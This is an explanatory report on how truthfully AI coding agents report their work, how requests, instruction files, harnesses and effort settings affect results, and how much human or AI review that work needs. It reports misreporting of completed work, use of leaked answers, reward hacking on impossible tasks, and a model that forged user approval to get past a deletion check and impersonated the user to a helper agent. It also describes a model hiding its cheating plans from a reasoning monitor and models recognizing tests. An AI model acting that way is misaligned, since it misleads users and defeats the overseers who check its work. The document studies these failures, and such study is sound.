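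The same card describes a second measure, an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions based on 2,100 invented scenarios. One model sets up each situation and plays the user, and another scores the tested model on several dozen behaviors. One of these is claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 did this less than previous models. Anthropic cautions that the scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models, so they don't indicate how often a programmer would encounter a false claim.

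Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it had the best audit scores of any model so far. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that it beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure. These results are encouraging, but a model can score well overall and still be dishonest in a particular way.

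For example, Opus 5, from July, behaved slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the audit as a whole. But when a coding environment contained a leaked answer, Opus 5 was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use it without telling the user. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 about level with the models before Opus 5 on that test, so the newer model reversed Opus 5's decline but showed no clear improvement over the earlier models.

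The largest reported gain is in summaries of code. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's guide to the Fable 5 card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, though the figures are second-hand.

The two rates in each row below come from the same test, but rates in different rows aren't comparable. Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time on one test, while the judge of training runs flagged it in 0.46% of cases.

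| What the developer counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the user on impossible coding tasks | o3: 47% | GPT-5: 17% |
| Deceptive responses in ordinary ChatGPT use | o3: 4.8% | GPT-5: 2.1% |
| Hacking impossible coding problems, plain prompt | Opus 4.6: 45% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20% |
| Final report contradicts the training run | Opus 4.6: 0.59% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |
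| Dishonest summaries of code | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |

### Models that expect a grader

Models often reason about being graded. At the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its longer coding runs, even though the prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic found a similar rate for Opus 5 on matched tasks. It also found internal signs that Mythos 5.1 sometimes recognized a test without writing that it had.

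A model might report its work more carefully when there are signs that the report will be checked than when it is working for a busy programmer. It might also falsely claim success more often, if it has learned that graders reward finished work. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for coding reports, so the rates measured in training may be lower or higher than those in ordinary use.

While monitoring its own staff's use of its models, Anthropic found rare cases in which Fable 5.1 invented a user's consent. In one, the model needed explicit approval before deleting something and got past the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. In another, a helper agent refused to post a code review without the user's direct order. Fable 5.1 then started a new helper and gave it instructions in the user's name, including the claim that the user had written the comments. An automatic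 safeguard blocked that attempt.

These cases resemble the 16 invented decisions in Transluce's study. Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of its monitored responses. That rate can't be compared with Transluce's 1.8% of sessions, because a session can contain hundreds of responses and the two organizations counted different faults.

### Developers who test their own models

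A developer that reports on its own model chooses the tests and decides what to publish. In the Fable 5.1 audit, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, helped run the sessions and judged them. A judge from the same family might share the tested model's blind spots and so accept its incorrect reports.

Outside testing provides little of the missing evidence. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 lists METR among the external evaluators, but METR (2026) studied whether the model could speed up AI research. Its summary doesn't assess alignment, which would include honesty, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

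The Fable 5.1 card also includes unfavorable results, which a company has little reason to invent. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the audit overall, and that it was more willing than recent models to assert things it knew were false when instructed to and when the harm seemed low. Anthropic also acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught some recent incidents, and it lists impossible tasks and very long runs among the audit's blind spots.

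Anthropic has been working on those two gaps. By the release of Opus 5.5, it had added longer tasks and impossible ones to its alignment testing. The November card for Fable 5.2 has a separate section on impossible tasks, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Such changes make the tests more useful, but newer results can't be compared with earlier ones unless Anthropic also runs the older models on the new scenarios.

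### A penalty that hid the cheating

Many checks on honesty depend on a model's written reasoning. Transluce's judge, for example, classified a case as flagrant if the agent's reasoning showed that it knew its claim was false. Such checks work only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, showed how training can make a model's reasoning less truthful. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could cheat on by making the tests pass without doing the work, and they penalized reasoning in which it planned to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

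Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning. The experiment means that a falling rate is more convincing when the judge can compare the report with commands and files, as the judge of Anthropic's training runs did. But one experiment doesn't show that the improvements developers report are false in the same way. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its reasoning more reliably than nearly all previous models, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

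### When research sounds better than it is

Errors are hardest to tell apart from false reports in open-ended work. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to invent a better way of training models, and the agent might find a method that barely helps but describe it as a clear advance in its write-up.

An agent's write-up may be inflated because the agent misjudged weak evidence or because it left out what went wrong. Either way the researcher reading it is misled, but only the second is dishonest. Even the newest models may judge evidence poorly. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the Fable 5.2 card, Anthropic describes the new model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after a biology test and says that it overrates small variations on existing work.

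The two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed to produce publishable research but described their experiments accurately. The AI reviewers the agents consulted may have helped keep their claims modest. Two papers are also too few to show how agents usually behave.

### Truthfulness compared with ability

Newer models probably make fewer false reports than older ones on the same tasks. Nearly all the developers' comparisons support this, with leaked answers as the main exception. There is less evidence that models have become more likely to admit failure when they fail. The best evidence is GPT-5's result on impossible coding tasks, but that result is more than a year old, and the model had been trained directly on similar tasks.

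More capable agents also need to report their work more truthfully, because people give them longer jobs, and reports on longer jobs usually contain more claims. If each claim has a one in 1,000 chance of contradicting the record, a message with five claims has a 0.5% chance of containing a false one, and a message with 50 claims has about a 5% chance. The chance per claim would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for the longer message to be as trustworthy as the shorter one. A false report on a longer job can also hide more unfinished work.

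By that standard, nobody has shown that truthfulness has kept pace. Anthropic's rate of contradicted reports fell by about two thirds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, but this was on a fixed set of tasks, and some of Mythos 5.1's predecessors had already reached a similar level. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, which included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, agents usually blamed a failed final test on something else and rarely checked. A user can reasonably put more trust in a newer model's "done" on work that the model nearly always completes, but still can't count on it to report its failures on work that it often fails.

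## How instructions, tools and effort change the result

If a model misreads tasks or reports failed work as finished, programmers can change the request, the project's standing instructions, the harness or the effort setting. In tests from 2026, precise requests sometimes made a large difference to success, while most other changes affected cost more than success.

### Permission to change nothing

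Bug reports often stay open after the bug has been fixed. ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, gave agents real bug reports along with code in which the bug was already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. GPT-5.4 mini did this on 24% of the tasks, and on 77% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if the bug was gone. Without that instruction, the best models, including Claude Opus 4.6, left the code alone on about 50% of the tasks.

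Those figures come from a blog post. In the group's later paper, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini started at 60.5% on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and rose to 88.5%. The blog post also included 135 tasks from lesser-known projects, but these hardly explain its lower starting figure. If the model had failed all 135 and scored 60.5% on the other 100, its overall score would still have been about 26%. The prompts or the scoring probably differed too.

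The researchers also tested the instruction on code that still needed work. For 150 tasks, they first applied an incorrect fix from a weaker model.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | GPT-5.4 mini, told it may abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told it may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left correctly fixed code alone (right) | 60.5% | 88.5% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
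| Left wrongly fixed code alone (wrong) | 77.3% | 93.6% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Solved the original, unfixed bug | 60.8% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 72.5% |

The instruction didn't stop the agents from fixing untouched bugs, but it made them more likely to leave a faulty fix in place. They left wrongly fixed code alone at least as often as correctly fixed code, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart. The wrongly fixed tasks were harder than average, which may partly explain this. Wrongly reporting that a bug is already fixed misleads the user just as any other false report of success does.

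The exact wording of the prompt affected the results. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code lowered its rate on fixed bugs to 36.5%, and telling it only to reproduce the bug before fixing it lowered the rate to 47.5%. With the second prompt, Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it edited code it had recognized as fixed.

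Doug Seven, who builds AI coding tools, argues in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026) that the models already had the ability but the request kept them from using it. "Fix this bug" implies that there is a bug, so Seven would ask the agent to check whether the code needs changing. This argument explains the results on bugs that were already fixed well, but the incorrect fixes show a weakness that asking the agent to check made worse.

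### One request, vague and checkable

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the repaired benchmark, provides a real example of an unclear request. One task was to add installed macOS applications to Vuls, a program that scans computers for known security holes. In short, the original request was:

> Add installed macOS apps to the scan. Keep their names as macOS returns them, apart from stray spaces.

The hidden test included an app, Sample.app, whose name macOS couldn't read. Agents reported it as "Sample.app" or copied the error text into the name, but the test expected "Sample". After engineers added the missing rule, all five systems they tried solved a task that every earlier setup had failed. A checkable version might read:

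> Add installed macOS apps to the scan. Keep their names as macOS returns them, apart from stray spaces. If macOS can't read an app's name, use its folder name without ".app". Leave any other unreadable field empty. For example, an unreadable app at /System/Applications/Sample.app should appear with the name "Sample" and no version. If the scan already does all this, change nothing and show me its output for that app.

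| Possible misreading | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| The name should be "Sample.app" | The rule about folder names |
| Error text belongs in the version field | The rule about empty fields |
| The scan should skip apps it can't read | The example with its expected result |
| The request means that something must change | The last sentence |

The longer request still doesn't cover everything. If two folders each contain an unreadable Sample.app, the agent has to decide whether to list one or both. Whoever wrote the request also had to know that names can be unreadable, which a programmer may learn only after seeing the first attempt. Few people write this much at the start. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed 4,782 real sessions and found that the first message averaged about 31 words, less than half the length of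 the longer request.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of them, and after the repairs all the strongest systems solved 15. That is a large effect, but the original requests had left out something the tests required. Adding detail to a request that is already clear would probably help much less.

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had agents state their understanding of a bug before editing code, which made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. An agent that has misread a task will restate its misreading. A programmer who read the statement could correct it, but nobody did in this experiment.

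### Standing instructions for a project

Many projects have a file of standing instructions like Woolf's AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agents on 438 tasks. Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on another, which could easily be chance. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the agent-generated files. The files increased costs by over 20% on average.

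*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had chosen a poor design or made a coding error, and facts about the project wouldn't have helped. But with only 17 tasks, the study had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement.

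*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the files cut average running time and output by about 20%, which is hard to reconcile with the higher costs in the larger study. One of Khatri's projects suggests how a file might save time. Its file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code then ran the whole suite about 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7.

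Agents generally follow instruction files, so an outdated one can lead them to break working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with an AGENTS.md file that contradicted how the existing code worked. Agents followed the code in about 4% of their choices, but in 91% after the researchers added one sentence to the instructions. Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

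A file that explains a project's conventions might still make changes easier to merge, which the tests in these studies mostly wouldn't detect.

### Stages, plans and supplied tests

Programmers often advise splitting a large job into smaller requests. Slinko and colleagues tried this with 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, giving four models each task either in one message or in three consecutive ones. Splitting roughly doubled the cost and didn't consistently change the success rate. It might still help a programmer who checks each stage, which this experiment didn't test because all the messages were fixed in advance.

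Dividing a job among several agents can make the result worse. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), a single agent with full specifications passed 88.6% of the tests, compared with 58.2% when separate agents each wrote part of the code. Both rates fell as the researchers removed detail from the specifications. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), agents decided for themselves when to split a task. Splitting helped on the tasks they chose, but one model split only two of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks.

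Plans have mixed effects too. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*From Plan to Action*, 2026) told four older models to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. The models solved more issues with this plan than without one, and repeating it every five steps helped further. A poor plan was worse than none, and adding sensible steps near the start sometimes reduced success. Current models may already work this way, so they may gain less from the plan.

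Supplied tests give an agent a definite target, but it may neglect whatever they don't measure, as in the data-table experiment described earlier. Having an agent write its own test first made little difference in Mehta's experiment, where GPT-5 solved 44.0% of tasks with this step and 44.4% without it.

### The same model in another harness

Terminal-Bench lists six models on version 2.1 both in their developer's own harness and in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's team.

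| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

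Fable 5's 2.7-point lead in Claude Code is too small to support a conclusion. If the two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is √(2.0² + 2.3²), or about 3.0 points. The leaderboard doesn't define its margins. If they are standard errors, a 95% margin would be about six points, and Gemini 3 Pro would be the only model in the table with a clear difference. That model did better in Terminus 2. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise.

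In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also reran models in the same harness to see how much results varied between identical runs. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

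The choice of harness did matter for some models. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue replies that hit a length limit. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's solve rate was 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A harness that suits one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

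Harnesses can matter more when the model has little room for its working history. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited that history to 20,480 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A harness that shortened old tool output and responded to repeated or stalled work raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Current models usually have far more room, so most users are unlikely to see a gain that large.

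Token use varies much more between harnesses than success does. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that success rates differed by up to eight points between three harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed roughly 40-fold. In a test of three open models in three harnesses, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 32% of the variation in success to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Much of the rest comes from chance and from particular combinations of task, model and harness. The model's share would be larger if the models differed more in ability.

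### Early stopping and effort

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes ends its turn on a long task before the work is done. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort, when the model thinks less and uses fewer tokens.

Early stopping wastes time, especially if an agent stops an hour into an overnight run. But the user can see that work remains and tell the agent to continue, whereas a false claim of completion hides the unfinished work.

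Anthropic suggests telling the model not to stop while requested work remains unfinished. Developers who add this instruction should check both whether more tasks get finished and whether false claims become more common, because pressure to act can make results worse. GPT-5.4 mini made more needless changes to code that was already fixed when its prompt told it to edit. Agents also don't usually fail by stopping early. In the test of three open models, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

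More effort improves results up to a point. In Anthropic's tests, raising the effort setting from medium to high, the default, improved Fable 5.2's scores on most coding and office-work evaluations. The next level, "xhigh", raised coding scores only slightly and used many more tokens. At low effort, Fable 5.2 scored close to what Fable 5.1 had achieved at higher settings, so a newer model can make up for less effort.

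Thinking longer did little to make agents question a false premise. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that were already fixed, it left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest effort they tested, a difference that could be chance. By contrast, permission to abstain raised the rate by 28 points.

### What has measured support

The best-supported way to make an agent more reliable is to state the required behavior precisely, including exact results for unusual cases. Telling the agent that it may change nothing also works when a bug report may be out of date, but someone should check the agent's claim that the bug is gone. Removing outdated project instructions should prevent some needless rewrites. The developer's own tests support raising effort to the default level.

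There is little evidence that generated project files, restating the task, or splitting it into several messages makes agents succeed more often. Switching harnesses is worth trying if costs are high or a particular model keeps hitting a limit, but a team should rerun its old setup before crediting the new one with any improvement.

Other common advice rests mostly on experience. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which grades the evidence for such practices, recommends saving an agent's temporary working information to files. It bases this on a company's blog post, an interview with engineers and the author's own experience. The advice may well be good, but that evidence doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete by following it.

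## How much human review is needed and who can supply it

Clearer requests prevent some failures, but someone still has to find the rest. The amount of review a job needs depends on how often the agent fails, how many of its failures the reviewer misses, and how much harm a missed failure does later.

### What it costs to delegate a job

Suppose a programmer takes 5 minutes to write a request and 15 to review the result. Doing the job by hand takes 60 minutes, whether from the start or after rejecting the agent's attempt. An error missed in review takes 600 minutes to trace and repair. The table shows the average minutes per job in three situations, based on these illustrative figures.

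| | 80% success, a quarter of failures missed | 80% success, one failure in 20 missed | 90% success, a quarter of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewing the result | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Redoing rejected work | 0.2 × 0.75 × 60 = 9 | 0.2 × 0.95 × 60 = 11.4 | 0.1 × 0.75 × 60 = 4.5 |
| Repairing missed errors | 0.2 × 0.25 × 600 = 30 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 600 = 6 | 0.1 × 0.25 × 600 = 15 |
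| Total | 59 | 37.4 | 39.5 |

In the first situation, delegating saves one minute over doing the job by hand. Missed failures affect one job in 20 but account for half of the time delegating takes. Catching more of them saves slightly more time than halving the agent's failure rate.

A quick skim can lose more time than it saves. If it takes five minutes and misses half of the failures, the average total time rises from 59 minutes to 76 when the agent succeeds 80% of the time. With no review, it is 125 minutes.

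The model leaves out human mistakes, which biases it against agents. If one in 20 hand-written jobs also contained an error that took 600 minutes to repair, doing a job by hand would take 90 minutes on average, including repairs.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

A team has to estimate its own figures for this model, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers. Each developer listed real tasks from a project they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7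 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

These developers had an average of five years' experience on large, mature projects, which left AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The models also predate the releases of late 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The difference between how fast developers thought they worked and their measured speed is a more lasting reason for caution, since many of the favorable accounts from late 2025 relied on programmers' own estimates.

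METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, because the first ranges from 38% less time to 9% more and the second from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers worked on other things while an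 agent ran, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". Neither trial measured how many of an agent's errors the developers missed, which is the most important input to the cost model.

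### What people say about reviewing agents' code

By May 2026, METR was also running surveys. METR (2026) calls them a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people have trouble answering complex questions about quantities. Questions about what people do when they review code are probably easier to answer.

LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. Another question found that 45% considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

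In the same survey, 82% of respondents say developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% say they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Much of this manual review may therefore be closer to the five-minute skim than to the 15-minute review.

The company that found people can't keep up with reviewing sells automated review, so it benefits from that finding, but independent researchers found much the same. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 41% said they often ran into false success. The 41% figure doesn't measure the share of jobs that false success affects.

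The participants weren't a representative sample. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid survey service, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Most participants (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding.

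Reviewing finished code can't prevent damage that an agent does while it works, such as the loss of PocketOS's database. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running privileged commands or changing a live system's settings, without a close look. The figure for other developers was 67%, which isn't significantly different.

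### How experienced developers supervise

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. The researchers describe this oversight as efficient rather than perfect. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but an agent that misreads the task can write tests that accept the wrong behavior.

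Programmers who plan with the agent can catch a misunderstanding of the task before it affects the code. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65% of respondents, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. A programmer who spends two minutes correcting a plan may avoid spending 15 minutes reviewing useless code and an hour replacing it.

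Developers restricted agents more in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 people, found that experienced developers kept agents away from core business logic and complex tasks. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, 13 of whom worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Even so, 11 of the 21 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code, which could make them worse reviewers over time.

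### Letting other agents review the code

If people can't review all the code, agents might do it for them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having a person review every change wastes the speed of AI coding, and that reading a list of changes is a poor way for people to find an agent's errors. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set level of risk.

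Estimates of how common AI review is depend on what is measured. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on it, but only 12% of Wu and colleagues' respondents relied on another AI tool when they reviewed code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found an AI review on 8.8% of the 2.83 million agent-written pull requests it identified on GitHub. An organization can use AI review without applying it to every change. The GitHub data also end in April 2026 and miss reviews that leave no recognizable signature.

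Agents catch some errors that tests miss. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 agent-written changes to Django that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. According to stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
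|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

For 12 cents, Opus 5.5 caught just over half of the wrong changes and raised few false alarms. If one in six incoming changes were wrong, about one in 11 of the changes it approved would still be wrong. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate, although two of them work on a product that uses an AI reviewer as a gate.

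The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original issue may not have required the behavior the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them could have been reasonable. The changes were also unusually hard to judge because the benchmark's tests had already filtered out the more obvious failures.

The cost model can also be run with Opus 5.5 in place of the human reviewer, using its catch rate and false alarm rate from this experiment. When the coding agent succeeds at 80% of jobs, this raises the average programmer time per job from 59 minutes to about 69, even though the review itself takes none. At 90% success, the average is about 39 minutes with either reviewer. Automated review can become a reasonable substitute on ordinary work as coding agents improve. If a missed error takes up ten times as much time, the average is again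 far lower with the human reviewer, at about 175 minutes compared with 284.

Review agents did worse in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 174 old pull requests that each introduced a known bug. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that chose a review agent by how useful its comments seemed could end up with one that misses most bugs.

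Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use AI review agents to assist human reviewers rather than to decide what gets merged. But the projects had merged all the changes in the benchmark, so whoever reviewed them had presumably missed the bugs too. The benchmark therefore can't show that people are better at finding bugs. It does suggest that an AI reviewer can find some of the bugs that people miss.

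Projects seem more willing to follow advice from human reviewers than from AI agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 56.5% of people's code suggestions and 16.6% of those from AI agents. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct but too minor to bother with.

The proposal's other safeguard, calling in a person when the agent is uncertain, is weaker because agents' confidence has so far been a poor guide to which of their changes are good. A rule that a person must review every change to the payment system doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

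### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would together miss 16% if their mistakes were independent. If they always missed the same errors, the second reviewer would add nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family nearly always miss the same errors because they share training data and design. It also argues that without a separate specification, the reviewer only compares the code with itself.

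Most AI review on GitHub is at some risk of this. In 84% of agent-written pull requests with an AI review, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, though it may have used a different model for the review.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews by Claude and other models on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The two Claude reviews also overlapped more. Both found about 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37% to 46% when the reviews came from different models.

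Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Song also couldn't verify some of the records of Claude's reviews. The results support the idea that models partly share blind spots, but even reviews by different models overlapped a great deal.

The reviewer's ability can matter more than its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version.

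| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts when it reviewed them. But when it reviewed Opus 4.7's solutions, it broke 13 that had passed and repaired only three that had failed. Opus 4.7 did as well alone as when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, and working alone cost less. These problems came with complete descriptions. A reviewer that lists faults without rewriting the code would do less damage.

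Having a different model review the work doesn't help much if the request is ambiguous, because both models may misread it in the same way. The person who made the request knows what they meant and can check a few results against that, even if an agent is better at searching 2,000 lines of code for a missing condition.

### Which work can go with light review

In the cost model, a review is worth its time when

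*f*(1 − *m*)(*E* − *H*) > *R*

Here *f* is the agent's failure rate, *m* is the share of failures the review misses, *E* is the later cost of a missed error, *H* is the cost of doing the job by hand, and *R* is the time the review takes. The table gives the failure rate above which a review is worth doing on a one-hour job, assuming the review catches three quarters of failures.

| Later cost of a missed error | 15-minute review pays above | One-minute check pays above |
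|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 33% | 2.2% |
| 10 hours | 3.7% | 0.25% |
| 100 hours | 0.34% | 0.02% |

Light review makes sense when an error would soon be obvious and easy to fix. A personal dashboard, a throwaway script or a first draft of documentation usually qualifies, and the user can review it by looking at the result. Light review can also be enough for even a long port if there is a working original, the tests are thorough, and someone checks the requirements the tests don't cover.

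Code that calculates payments, controls who can see private data or changes the structure of a live database needs close review by someone who knows that part of the system. Errors there can stay hidden for weeks and cost far more than the original job. If a review takes 15 minutes and a missed error causes 100 hours of work, skipping the review is justified only if the agent fails less than about once in 300 jobs. Showing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 900 successes in a row. A second review by a capable model from another developer adds little cost. A person has to approve any irreversible action before it happens.

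Some work, such as the internal design of a growing program, is hard to check, but a single mistake in it does little harm. Small design faults add up, though, so a team could review the plan and read a sample of the changes.

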